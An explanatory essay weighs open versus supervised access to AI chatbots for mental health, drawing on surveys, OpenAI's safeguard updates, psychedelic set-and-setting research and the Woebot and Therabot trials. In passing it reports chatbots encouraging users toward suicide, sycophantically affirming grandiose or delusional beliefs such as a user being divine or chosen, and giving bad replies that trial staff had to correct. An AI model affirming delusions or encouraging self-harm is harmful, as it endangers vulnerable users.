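Users' ratings depend heavily on whom researchers ask. Bernaerts and colleagues recruited volunteers from the public, 80% of whom found the conversations helpful and 11% of whom reported negative experiences. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 74.8% found AI helpful often or very often, while 3.0% found it harmful that often. The German patients' ratings averaged only 59 out of 100 for their experience and 50 for trustworthiness. Of the 197 patients who answered a question about crises, 121 had used a chatbot during one, and 82 of those (68%) said it hadn't helped.

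A public call for chatbot users probably attracts people who like chatbots. A clinic sample could have the opposite bias, because people whose chatbot had helped them enough might never have come to the clinic. The patients also decided what counted as a crisis, so the figure covers anything from a terrible evening to a suicide attempt. Even so, the result is awkward for an argument that relies so heavily on the assistant being available in the middle of the night.

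### The counterfactual argument

The argument for open access is counterfactual: it depends on what would have happened to the same people without the assistant. Let *N* be the number of people a route reaches, and *b* the average net benefit to each of them, compared with what they would otherwise have had and after subtracting any harm. Open access does more good than structured deployment if

*N*(open) × *b*(open) > *N*(structured) × *b*(structured)

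Supporters of structured deployment usually argue about how much a chatbot helps each user, while supporters of open access usually argue about how many people it reaches. A chatbot that helps each user a little can do more good in total than one that helps each user a lot, if it reaches enough people.

Harm can reverse this. Say that a share *p* of open-access users come to serious harm and get worse by *L* points on a symptom scale, while everyone else gains *g* points on average. Then

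*b*(open) = (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*

All the numbers in the following example are assumed, and the points are points of improvement on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire.

- Structured deployment reaches 50,000 people, who gain 3 points each on average after allowing for harm.
- Open access reaches 500,000 people, and those who avoid serious harm gain 0.5 points each on average.
- Users who come to serious harm get 10 points worse.

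Structured deployment produces 50,000 × 3 = 150,000 points of benefit. Open access would produce 250,000 if it harmed nobody. The two routes are equal when

500,000 × [0.5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*] = 150,000

0.5 − 10.5*p* = 0.3

*p* = 0.2 / 10.5 ≈ 0.019

So open access stops being better once it seriously harms about 1.9% of its users, or some 9,500 people.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumed gain. If unharmed users gained a full point, open access could harm up to 6.4% of its users and still be the better option. If they gained 0.3 points, it could not be the better option even if it harmed no one. The threshold is not directly comparable with the 3.0% of people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey who often found AI harmful, because a harmful conversation isn't the same as a ten-point rise in depression, and the people surveyed were at much higher risk than most users.

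A country can have both routes, although the inequality treats them as alternatives. A clinic can prescribe a tested chatbot while other people keep using ChatGPT. If open access takes nobody away from better care, it only has to be better than nothing for the people who use it. With the same assumed numbers, that is true until *p* reaches 0.5 / 10.5, or about 4.8%. When *p* is between 1.9% and 4.8%, structured deployment does more good in total, but shutting down open access would still leave people worse off. Supporters quoted in *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* also suggest that chatbots could free clinicians' time for more serious cases, which would increase the reach of structured care too.

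Critics of the Illinois ban on AI therapy make an informal version of this argument. Greg Beato, co-author of a book on the benefits of AI, complained in the libertarian magazine Reason that officials praised the law as protecting the public without mentioning how many people in the state go untreated. *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that people will use AI for therapeutic conversations with or without licensed professionals, so letting professionals take part is safer. This is a good argument against forbidding therapists to use chatbots, but hardly one for leaving therapists out, and R Street would be happy with structured deployment alongside open access.

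### Access to a chatbot is not access to treatment

The case for open access depends on users benefiting, and their satisfaction can't establish that they do. In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who used to direct the National Institute of Mental Health and sees great promise in chatbots, describes the evidence on their effectiveness as thin.

Assistants can produce replies that look like therapy. In *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave 54 simulated messages about everyday distress to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two coders with clinical training found that 89.5% of the 162 replies validated the user's feelings and 84.6% suggested ways to deal with the emotion, but only 35.2% included questions or other invitations to explore the experience. Therapists usually help patients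 work out for themselves what they feel, whereas the models more often supplied an explanation. The researchers warn that resembling a therapeutic technique is not evidence of benefit. None of the messages involved suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania.

Some more direct evidence comes from *Could AI Tools Actually Help Us Feel Better?*, an INSEAD Knowledge essay by a psychologist who studies these tools. The psychologist's team tested four short chatbot exercises, such as expressing gratitude or reflecting on sources of meaning. Participants reported better mood and less anxiety after a single conversation, which lasted 8 to 10 minutes on average. These results are encouraging, but the exercises were structured and had a clear end, and mood straight afterwards is weak evidence about depression a month later. The psychologist also argues against simply handing mental health support to general-purpose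 chatbots.

Supporters can reply that most users aren't asking for treatment. Only 34% of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants wanted AI to act like a therapist. Many wanted help organising their thoughts or getting through a bad hour, and a conversation can be worth having even if it doesn't cure anything. The INSEAD essay adds that in many cases AI replaces "nothing".

Most people in these surveys had a therapist, a prescription or a friend they trusted. Without the chatbot, they might have phoned someone or waited for their next therapy session, so it is often wrong to compare the chatbot with no help at all. The argument for open access is strongest for people who have none of these supports. Varadarajan and colleagues found that AI was the only support for 16.3% of their participants, and that 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. These users have the most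 to gain or lose from a chatbot's replies.

### Delayed care

A chatbot that makes people feel slightly better could lead them to put off treatment that would have helped much more. In the worked example, structured care provides a benefit of 3 points and the assistant 0.5. If one user in six gave up care that effective because of the assistant, the loss would cancel the assistant's entire benefit, even if it directly harmed nobody.

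KFF found that 42% of adults who had used AI for mental health followed up with a mental health professional, while 58% of those who had used it for physical health saw a doctor or other provider. The lower figure is not necessarily a warning, because some of the people who did not follow up had a minor question and others could not have got an appointment anyway. Seven per cent of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care, which might lead them towards it or away from it.

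PBS reports that about eight in ten American adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, compared with about three in ten from AI, and concludes that AI hasn't stopped people from seeing doctors. These figures cover health in general, though, and someone who sees a doctor about a knee may still avoid a therapist. The INSEAD essay reports that the short chatbot exercises increased participants' interest in therapy, and Insel imagines chatbots as the "front door" to the mental health system, with staff who book appointments and direct transfers to crisis services.

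General assistants have not yet been shown to be an effective route into professional care. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 89.1% of participants had seen AI suggest professional or crisis support, but those who saw it more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with roughly double the odds of contacting a trusted person, though a survey taken at one time can't show that the suggestions caused the contact. Finding out whether assistants delay care would require a study that follows similar people with and without them and checks who eventually gets treatment.

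### Severe harm to a few

Adding up points assumes that many small gains can make up for one large loss. If open access seriously harmed 1% of users in the worked example, it would still score higher, by 197,500 points to 150,000, but 5,000 people would be much worse off. Many people would reject that trade-off despite the higher total, and no number of points can sensibly represent a suicide.

The harm is also unlikely to fall evenly. Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants with recent suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits to other participants, but more harmful experiences and more reliance on AI. Even if users benefit on average, the harms could therefore outweigh the benefits for the people at greatest risk.

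Insel replies that some people also die by suicide while in therapy. He cites an estimate that roughly half of those who die by suicide each year are in treatment for a mental disorder, and says the important question is whether chatbots make things better or worse. That is the right question, but a comparison with therapy patients can't answer it, because people who reach therapy differ from people who open ChatGPT. Supporters of open access can add that restrictions also harm people. There may be a transcript and a lawsuit when a chatbot encourages someone to die, but when someone dies because they had nobody to talk to that night, no record connects the death to a rule about chatbots.

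This reply shows why it would be unfair to count only the harms of use. But those harms aren't necessarily fixed, and it is more practical to make the assistants safer while keeping them open.

### What OpenAI says it has changed

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the assistant that most people in these surveys used. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to professional care. It reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. In OpenAI's underlying tests, the share of responses that followed its rules rose from 27% to 92% for prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% for prompts about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

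These are large improvements, and the starting figure for psychosis shows how badly they were needed. But OpenAI both wrote the rules and reported the results, and the tests measured ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to users afterwards. Even a reply that follows the rules may not help much. Insel notes that giving a crisis line's number has become the standard safe response, although there is little evidence that it works. In the one study of uptake he knows of, about a third of users said they would follow through, and nobody verified how many called.

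In 2026 OpenAI announced updates to help ChatGPT recognise risk from cues that build up over time, so that it can refuse harmful details or steer the user towards something safer. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It also reports that a California court has combined mental health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding. The lawsuits give the company a strong reason both to improve its safeguards and to describe them favourably.

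In May 2026 OpenAI began introducing Trusted Contact. According to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature* (2026), a user over 18 can nominate one adult, whom the company may notify if it has serious concerns about self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* says the notification includes advice on how to help. The feature fits Varadarajan and colleagues' finding that suggestions to contact friends and family were associated with more human contact than referrals to professionals were. Because nominating a contact is optional, the feature also keeps access open.

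The main weakness of ChatGPT's trusted contact feature may be that it is optional. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to a message about suicide. People with no recent suicidal thoughts clearly preferred replies that offered crisis resources or a human to replies that kept the conversation going. Participants with two or more signs of high risk showed almost no such preference. The people who most need a trusted contact may therefore be the least likely to name one. If OpenAI made the feature compulsory, some of them would probably stop telling ChatGPT how they felt.

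## The case from psychedelic research: set and setting

A trusted contact changes who is around a ChatGPT user but does not change the chatbot. Psychedelic researchers have argued for more than sixty years that the circumstances in which a person takes a drug help determine whether it heals or harms. They divide these circumstances into *set* and *setting*. Set is what a person brings to the experience: mood, personality, expectations, intentions and preparation. Setting is the physical, social and cultural surroundings, including who is present. The same dose of a psychedelic such as LSD or psilocybin (the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms") may give one person a sense of unity with everything and another several hours of terror.

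Applied to chatbots, this idea leads to a third position, alongside confining them to clinics and leaving access open. On this view, whether ChatGPT is safe for depressed people depends on which people use it, what state they are in, and who is nearby, so researchers should design and test those conditions as carefully as they test the chatbot. The position depends on the psychedelic evidence and on the comparison between a drug and a chatbot, and both have serious gaps.

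### From Leary to a 30-item checklist

The idea of set and setting is older than the term. Hartogsohn (2017), in *Constructing drug effects*, traces it from the Club des Hashischins in 19th-century Paris to the psychedelic therapists of the 1950s, who already relied on techniques besides the drug. Timothy Leary, a Harvard psychologist, then made the idea famous.

Leary, Litwin and Metzner (1963), in *Reactions to psilocybin administered in a supportive environment*, describe giving psilocybin to 175 people from various backgrounds. Their questionnaires covered 98 first experiences. The size of the group and the atmosphere seemed to matter a good deal, and people who felt apprehensive beforehand tended to enjoy the drug less. But an apprehensive person might have a worse time anywhere, and a questionnaire can't separate the effect of the person's mood from the effect of the setting. According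 to *The American Trip*, published by the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), Leary claimed that set and setting determine 99% of a person's response, a figure that a study like this one could not support.

The psychiatrist Norman Zinberg, in *Drug, Set, and Setting*, extended the idea beyond psychedelics. He worried at first about drug users who lost control, but after years of clinical work he decided that he couldn't explain them without also explaining the many users who kept it. Clinicians rarely meet those people, so anyone who builds a theory from patients will tend to blame the drug for everything. The evidence on chatbots has the same problem, since lawsuits and case reports describe only the users who came to harm.

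Hartogsohn adds the idea of a "collective" set and setting, meaning the social forces that shape each person's set and setting. For example, frightening press coverage of LSD could make users more anxious and bad experiences more likely.

In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London proposed a biological reason why the effects of psychedelics might be unusually sensitive to context. The drugs stimulate a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2A, which the researchers think makes the brain more changeable and so more easily influenced by a person's mood and surroundings. They also surveyed 266 people before and after a psychedelic experience the respondents had planned themselves. Those who felt ready, had a clear intention and took the drug in a therapeutic setting were more likely to have a "peak" experience, which predicted better well-being two weeks later. Those who trusted the people around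 them had fewer difficult experiences. But the respondents had chosen their own company, and people with trustworthy friends may cope better in general.

If context changes a drug's effects, trial reports should describe that context. But a review of 33 clinical psychedelic studies found that many left out basics such as the location and physical environment. In *An international Delphi consensus for reporting of setting in psychedelic clinical trials*, Pronovost-Morgan, Greenway and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 89 researchers, clinicians and former trial participants from 17 countries what trials should report. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer repeated surveys anonymously and see the group's earlier results.

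The first round produced 770 suggestions, which the researchers condensed into 49 items. An item needed at least 70% of the experts to rate it important or very important. After debate and rewording, 30 items made up the final guidelines, known as ReSPCT:

- **Physical environment (7 items)**, including location, lighting, access to nature and the privacy of the bathroom.
- **Dosing session (10 items)**, including who is present and in what role, the music, the dose, interruptions, and how much control the participant has.
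- **Therapeutic framework (8 items)**, including preparation, the number of sessions, staff qualifications, follow-up, and how staff describe the drug's effects beforehand.
- **Subjective experience (5 items)**: trust, physical comfort, physical safety, psychological and cultural safety, and the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond and shared goals between patient and therapist.

The guidelines record what experts believe matters. Pronovost-Morgan and colleagues did not recruit anyone who thinks the psychedelic experience is only a by-product of the drug's action, and they say researchers still need to test how much each item matters. The experts were also divided on the basic concept. In the last round, 37% agreed that researchers can study set and setting separately and 42% disagreed. The disagreement is understandable because a problem with one can cause a problem with the other, as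 when someone takes psilocybin alone because she trusts nobody.

### Testing whether the setting changes the drug

A quiet room and a kind nurse would probably make most patients feel better, with or without a drug. Supporters of set and setting claim something stronger, that the surroundings alter the effect of the drug itself. The Imperial researchers proposed a trial with four groups to test this, combining drug or placebo with supportive or plain surroundings. If *Y* is a group's average improvement, then the interaction between drug and setting is

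[*Y*(drug, supportive) − *Y*(placebo, supportive)] − [*Y*(drug, plain) − *Y*(placebo, plain)]

Suppose patients improve by 7 points with the drug and support, 4 with placebo and support, 3 with the drug in plain surroundings, and 2 with placebo in plain surroundings. The drug adds 3 points (7 − 4) with support but only 1 point (3 − 2) in plain surroundings. The difference between these two effects, 2 points, is the interaction, and it shows that the setting changes the drug's effect.

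If the first group had improved by only 5 points, the interaction would be zero. Support and the drug would each help, but neither would change the other's effect. A clinic might still want to offer both, but a company could reasonably say that testing its drug without therapy had shown what the drug does.

Researchers have hardly ever run this experiment well. Giving someone a strong dose in deliberately poor surroundings is hard to justify, which is why the Imperial group suggested using low doses. Bender, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychedelic Therapies*, write that the 20th-century trials of this type, which tested LSD for alcohol problems, had significant design flaws, and that nobody has published one this century. They consider the evidence for set and setting substantial, but add that no randomised trial has established that one kind of psychological support works better than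 another for any disorder.

Some evidence suggests that setting is not decisive. *Effectiveness of ketamine-assisted psychotherapy as a treatment for treatment-resistant depression* reviews studies of ketamine, an anaesthetic that also alters consciousness. In some of the studies, staff adapted the surroundings to make patients feel safe and comfortable. In others, researchers took a more clinical approach and barely mentioned the surroundings. Both groups reported largely positive results. If setting were decisive, we would expect a gap between them, although the reports contain too little detail on setting to show that it made no difference.

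### A supervised session, step by step

Modern trials mostly follow a similar procedure, which begins with screening. Staff take a medical and psychiatric history and usually exclude people who have had psychosis or bipolar disorder, or whose close relatives have. These are contraindications, meaning they make the treatment too risky for that person. In *How to set up a psychedelic study*, a guide by several British research teams, Glennon, Bird and colleagues (2025) call for reconsidering the exclusion rules on suicidality, psychosis risk and previous psychedelic use.

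In *Psilocybin can occasion mystical-type experiences*, Griffiths, Richards and colleagues (2006) gave psilocybin to 36 healthy volunteers who had never taken a hallucinogen. A clinical psychologist and a clinically trained social worker first prepared each volunteer over several meetings, eight hours in all, to build trust and go over the person's life history. They told volunteers that the session might bring personal insight but did not describe the mystical experiences the study would measure.

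During the session, which lasted about eight hours, the volunteer lay on a couch in a room resembling a living room, with an eye mask and headphones playing classical music. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Probe Psychedelic Psilocybin* reports that the monitors calmed anxious volunteers with talk or touch. Afterwards 22 of the 36 described a mystical experience, and two months later 67% rated the session among the most meaningful experiences of their lives.

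Participants in psychedelic studies take the drug only a few times. In *Psilocybin occasioned mystical-type experiences*, each of 18 volunteers had five sessions a month apart, four with different doses of psilocybin and one with a placebo. Many treatment trials use one or two doses.

In the last stage, integration, staff meet the patient again to discuss what happened and what, if anything, she should do about it. They also ask about lingering effects, such as the rare disorder in which visual distortions persist after the drug has worn off. A patient may come out of a session certain that she has recovered a memory of childhood abuse. Psychedelics can make an experience feel intensely real whether or not it is accurate, so she may need help living with the uncertainty before she confronts her family.

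All this is expensive, and not every legal system requires it. Oregon lets adults take psilocybin with a facilitator who needs a high school diploma and at least 120 hours of training, but no clinical licence. Poppe, Villiger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Ethical Issues in Training for Psychedelic Therapy* that the facilitator must offer integration, but the client may decline it. Even this lighter version costs $1,500 to $3,200 a session, according to Al-Sibai's *People Are Taking Massive Doses of Psychedelic Drugs*.

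### Harm with and without supervision

Supervision doesn't prevent frightening experiences. Of the 18 volunteers in *Psilocybin occasioned mystical-type experiences*, seven (39%) felt extreme anxiety or fear at the higher doses. But they had trained staff beside them, and lasting harm appears to be rare in carefully run studies. Clinical trials this century have given psychedelics to roughly 2,000 people without recording a case of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder. Even if the researchers would have caught every case, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 670, by a standard rule for estimating risk when no cases have been observed.

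Outcomes look much worse in surveys of people who took the drugs on their own. *Survey study of challenging experiences after ingesting psilocybin mushrooms* (Carbonaro et al., 2016) collected responses from 1,993 people. Of these, 11% had put themselves or others at risk of physical harm, and 2.7% had received medical help. Among those whose experience was more than a year old, 7.6% had sought treatment for lasting psychological symptoms. Still, 84% of respondents thought they had benefited.

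Comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show how much supervision helps. Carbonaro and colleagues asked each person about their single worst experience, so the percentages aren't rates per user or per dose. They also relied on volunteers, and people with a dramatic story may have been more willing to respond. The trials screened out many of the people most likely to come to harm and gave participants a measured dose of a known drug, while people at home may misjudge the amount or combine it with cannabis. Any real difference in harm could come from the screening, the dose, the monitors or all of them.

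Trials may also miss harm. The newsletter Ecstatic Integration's *Therapists on psychedelic trials express concerns over safety and ethics* draws on interviews with ten trial therapists in 2026. One had seen three of eight participants develop suicidal thoughts after they stopped their antidepressants to enter a trial and then got a placebo or no benefit. Another said that researchers often watch for adverse events for only about 30 days. Some of the therapists had approached the newsletter because they were worried, so their accounts can't show how common these problems are. But they do show that structure can itself cause harm, since the participants who became suicidal had stopped their medicine to follow the protocol.

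The guide can also be a danger, because people on psychedelics are especially open to influence. Poppe and colleagues point out that this leaves them vulnerable to a therapist who enjoys acting as a guru. The Swiss psychiatrist Samuel Widmer obtained a special permit to use psychedelics in 1986, and the authorities revoked it seven years later over allegations of malpractice. He carried on, and founded a community that critics have called cult-like. Setting therefore includes the guide's beliefs and motives, and whether anyone checks them.

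### Whether companies can leave out the therapy

In 2024 the FDA declined to approve therapy assisted by MDMA (ecstasy) for post-traumatic stress disorder. The applicant, Lykos, a company that grew out of MAPS, had combined the drug with extensive psychotherapy. The FDA had described psychedelic therapies as a "black box", and Pronovost-Morgan and colleagues think the difficulty of accounting for context contributed to the rejection. Other companies concluded that they should play down the therapy and concentrate on the drug. One trial therapist told Ecstatic Integration that the job title had changed from "therapist" to "facilitator" to "monitor".

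Compass Pathways and AtaiBeckley, two of these companies, say participants get "psychological support". According to another therapist, Definium says it provides only informed consent, safety monitoring during the session and follow-up assessments, with no preparation or integration.

The drugs have outperformed placebo under these conditions. Compass reported in June 2025 that a single 25 mg dose of psilocybin lowered depression scores on a 60-point scale by 3.6 points more than placebo after six weeks, in patients whom other treatments had failed. Definium, then called MindMed, found that one dose of LSD reduced anxiety more than placebo did. Because everyone in these trials received the same support, the results can't show how much more the patients would have improved with full psychotherapy, or how much less with reduced support.

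Critics say the therapy happens anyway. A therapist with first-hand experience told Ecstatic Integration that trials by all three companies "100% involve therapy before, during, and after medicine sessions". The companies hire qualified therapists, who won't necessarily stop using their skills when a frightened patient asks for help. According to *A Systematic Review of Reporting Practices in Psychedelic Clinical Trials*, reports of psychedelic trials also describe key details of their psychological support less fully than reports of comparable non-psychedelic trials do.

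This matters most once a drug goes on sale. A British trial therapist said that AtaiBeckley was telling investors its drugs could be given like Spravato, a ketamine-like nasal spray, in a two-hour visit with a nurse monitoring safety. If skilled therapists had contributed to the trial results without recognition, patients in those clinics could do worse than patients in the trials.

*Toward Consensus in Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy* (Modesto-Lowe, Sgambato and Chaplin, 2025) describes psychotherapy as essential for safety and effectiveness. The evidence it discusses is less decisive. In a survey by Bender and colleagues, 40 practitioners who had overseen 1,656 sessions between them reached no consensus on how to support patients. Bender and colleagues say that psychotherapy carries its own risks, which a psychedelic may amplify. They suspect that the companies minimise psychotherapy partly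 to win approval quickly, and they warn against assuming that results from drug-focused trials apply to treatment with more extensive support.

Decades of practice favour having someone present for safety. Nobody has yet shown that patients need psychotherapy in order to benefit.

Regulators are moving ahead without an answer. In 2026 the FDA was granting psychedelic companies national priority vouchers, which promise a faster review, and President Trump had endorsed the companies from the Oval Office. In Australia, specially authorised psychiatrists have been able to prescribe psilocybin for treatment-resistant depression and MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder since 2023. Specifying a good setting is harder than licensing a drug or a psychiatrist. Modesto-Lowe and colleagues note that the Australian rules are strict about who may prescribe but lack clear standards for the therapy.

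### Chatbots as guides during drug sessions

Some people already use chatbots as part of the setting when they take psychedelics. Al-Sibai describes the case of a man called Peter, first reported by MIT Technology Review, who took eight grams of psilocybin mushrooms in 2023 while using ChatGPT. It made him a calming playlist and reassured him, much as a human "trip sitter" would. Deep into the experience, he imagined himself as an all-seeing "higher consciousness beast". He found the session transformative, but a sycophantic chatbot is an unsuitable trip sitter for someone who might start to believe such a thing. Other users have tried specialised chatbots such as TripSitAI and The Shaman.

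A chatbot also tends to talk when a human monitor would stay quiet. In GreenState's *AI is guiding psychedelic trips*, a psychotherapist at MAPS says that in psychedelic therapy "you try not to talk as much as you can". A good monitor may sit in silence for an hour, but a chatbot can offer little except conversation. It can't notice that someone has stopped breathing normally or is heading for a balcony. VICE's *Researchers Tried to Get AI Chatbots High* describes a test in which researchers prompted five language models to write first-person accounts of drug experiences. Even a convincing account isn't evidence that a model can look after someone during a real drug experience.

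American companies now prescribe ketamine online for use at home, and Macintyre warns that some patients use general-purpose chatbots as therapists while they take it, often without telling the prescriber. Macintyre argues that this disrupts both set and setting, which depend on trained people, and advises clinicians to ask about AI use routinely and document the conversation, since they may bear some responsibility once they know.

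### From the session protocol to the chatbot

Evans (2025), in *What AI harm reduction can learn from psychedelic integration*, describes people who come to believe that their chatbot is conscious or divine. In his account, the belief often follows a period of intense use, sometimes during a difficult time in the person's life. At some point the conversation feels different, the chatbot acquires a name, and it tells the user that they have a special role in history. Evans thinks these experiences resemble psychedelic and mystical ones, and that methods of integration and harm reduction could help. He doesn't treat every such experience as an illness and, following the philosopher William James, asks whether it leads to a better life.

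Evans writes about extreme cases and offers an analogy rather than a trial. *Harnessing placebo*, which Hartogsohn co-wrote, extends set and setting to medicine in general, on the grounds that context shapes the effects of ordinary treatments too. Neither work provides a protocol for someone who talks to ChatGPT about low mood. The last column of this table is an inference from the psychedelic procedure, and researchers would have to test the proposal in each row.

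| Element | Psychedelic session | Possible equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Staff turn away people with a history of psychosis | Questions about psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts before use |
| Preparation | Several meetings about aims and expectations | A talk about what the chatbot is for, its tendency to agree, and whom to call in a crisis |
| People present | Trained monitors in the room | A clinician who reviews conversations, or a friend who knows about them |
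| Dose | One or a few sessions, weeks apart | Limits on length and frequency, with an end date |
| Surroundings | A calm room with few interruptions | A planned time of day, rather than in bed at 3 a.m. |
| Integration | Meetings to make sense of the experience | Regular talks with a person about what the chatbot said and what the user did about it |

Preparation and integration look easiest to transfer, because a therapist could provide both to a patient who uses ordinary ChatGPT without anyone having to read her private conversations. A patient might bring in the advice she got about leaving her husband, and the therapist could ask what she had told the chatbot about him and what she had left out. But most of the Belgian patients in Bernaerts and colleagues' survey had not told their therapists that they used a chatbot, so therapists would first have to ask patients whether they use one.

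Screening and limits require someone who can refuse access. A clinic can refuse to provide a drug or its own chatbot, but it can't stop a patient it turns away from typing the same message into a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, that she already uses for work.

### Where the comparison fails

A psychedelic session has a beginning and an end, so staff know which day carries the greatest risk and can plan their precautions around it. Chatbot use is more like a habit. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on psychosis associated with AI, notes that most cases begin with innocuous everyday use, after which the chatbot gradually affirms and amplifies unusual beliefs. Screening on the first day could easily miss someone who becomes unwell in the fifth month. Many psychedelic users also prepare themselves beforehand, which someone who started using a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet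 would not have done.

The difference also affects how much time supervision takes. Two monitors at an eight-hour session work 16 hours in total. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes a day uses it for about 122 hours a year, so one person following every conversation live would work more than seven times as long. Human supervision of a chatbot therefore has to rely on samples, alerts or summaries, any of which can miss an important conversation.

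Psychedelics may also be a special case. If the Imperial researchers are right about the 5-HT2A receptor, these drugs make people unusually sensitive to their surroundings for a few hours. A chatbot does nothing comparable to the brain's chemistry. Context may still matter a great deal to a lonely or sleepless user, but researchers can't use the size of its effect on psychedelic experiences to estimate its effect on chatbot use.

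The most serious problem is that a chatbot is both the agent and part of the setting. If a patient on LSD decides that she is a prophet, the monitor can gently decline to agree, and the drug takes no part in the conversation. A chatbot delivers the supposed treatment, keeps the user company and comments on what is happening, so its sycophancy affects all three. It also responds to the user's set. If she arrives suspicious and asks leading questions, its replies are based partly on her suspicion.

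*Technological folie à deux* (2025) uses simulations to illustrate how a user and a chatbot can amplify each other's beliefs, and argues that the chatbot's limitations alone can't explain the psychological risks. The user also sets the pace of the conversation. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use language models, contrasts this with therapy, where a trained person decides when to stay on a subject and when to move on. Someone who keeps going over the same humiliation might need a change of subject, but a chatbot that follows her lead may help her stay on it.

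This overlap makes it harder to separate a chatbot from its conditions of use. An instruction to end conversations after half an hour looks like a limit on the dose, but a company would write it into the product, and it might change the tone of the conversation well before the half hour was up. Researchers can get a cleaner test by varying human support instead of the chatbot's instructions. They could give the same version of a chatbot to half of their participants, then assign half of each group to a weekly conversation with a trained person. Comparing the four groups would show whether human support changes the chatbot's effect or simply helps people by itself. The company would have to keep the model unchanged until the trial was over.

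## Do purpose-built chatbots work in trials?

Most trials of purpose-built chatbots give one group the chatbot, along with any supervision that comes with it, and the other group a booklet or a place on a waiting list. Depression usually improves more in the chatbot group, by roughly two to three and a half points on the 27-point PHQ-9. The results for anxiety conflict, and there is very little evidence that purpose-built chatbots do better than a good alternative. Many of the researchers work for, or hold shares in, the companies that make the chatbots.

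### Woebot and the e-book

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot, Woebot. The researchers used a university community's social media site to recruit 70 people aged 18 to 28 who considered themselves to have symptoms of depression and anxiety. Over two weeks, 34 of them had up to 20 sessions with Woebot of self-help based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The other 36 got an information e-book from the National Institute of Mental Health.

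Depression fell more in the Woebot group than in the comparison group, with an effect size of about 0.44, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

An e-book is only a slightly harder comparison than a waiting list. The students knew which one they had, and those who had hoped for a chatbot may have been disappointed to get an e-book. The trial was also very short. The PHQ-9 covers symptoms over the past two weeks, so the final questionnaire included the whole treatment period, from the first day. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, was one of the three researchers.

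### Therabot

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published the Therabot trial in March 2025, the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot that generates its own replies. Dartmouth College funded it, according to a summary by the college's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, where Jacobson works. The researchers recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. At the start, 142 had symptoms of major depression, 116 had symptoms of generalised anxiety disorder and 89 were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. The researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis.

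Researchers assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For the first four weeks, the app prompted the Therabot group every day to start a conversation. For the next four weeks, that group could still use the app but got no prompts. The waitlist group got access to Therabot after eight weeks.

Nearly everyone in the Therabot group tried it. Those who did sent an average of 260 messages each, with a range of 1 to 1,557, and used it for an average of 6.18 hours in total. They rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with human therapists.

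Staff read Therabot's replies only after it had sent them. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and contacted participants 13 times to correct bad replies, such as medical advice. That is 28 interventions in a group of 106 people, or about one for every four. The trial therefore tested Therabot with staff supervision, and nobody knows how the participants would have done without it.

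One strength of the trial is that only seven people dropped out over eight weeks, very few for a study of an app. Another is that the researchers tried to give both groups similar amounts of contact with staff. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review, also lists weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and about 27% were already getting other treatment, including 17 people who had both medication and psychotherapy. Around 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. People who answer an advertisement for an AI therapy trial probably also think better of AI than most patients do.

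### How large Therabot's effect was

After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list. The difference, 3.50 points, is the best estimate of what Therabot added. The standard deviations of these changes were 6.12 and 6.03, or about 6.08 when combined, so

*d* = (6.13 − 2.63) / 6.08 ≈ 0.58

This is a medium effect. By eight weeks the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points, and the same calculation gives about 0.62.

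The published paper gives about 0.85 for depression at four weeks, which counts as large. The researchers did not divide the difference in points by a standard deviation. They used a statistical model that treats scores as ordered categories and estimates an odds ratio (*OR*): how many times greater the odds of a lower score were with Therabot than without it. They then converted the logarithm of that ratio into an effect size with a standard formula:

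*d* = ln(*OR*) × √3 / π

An effect size of 0.85 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 4.7. The conversion assumes that underlying depression severity follows a logistic distribution, a particular bell-shaped curve, and it expresses the effect on the model's own scale instead of in PHQ-9 points. The method is legitimate, but the gap between Therabot's 0.85 and another chatbot's 0.4 may be due as much to different methods as to the chatbots themselves. The 0.58 figure is closer to what most other trials report.

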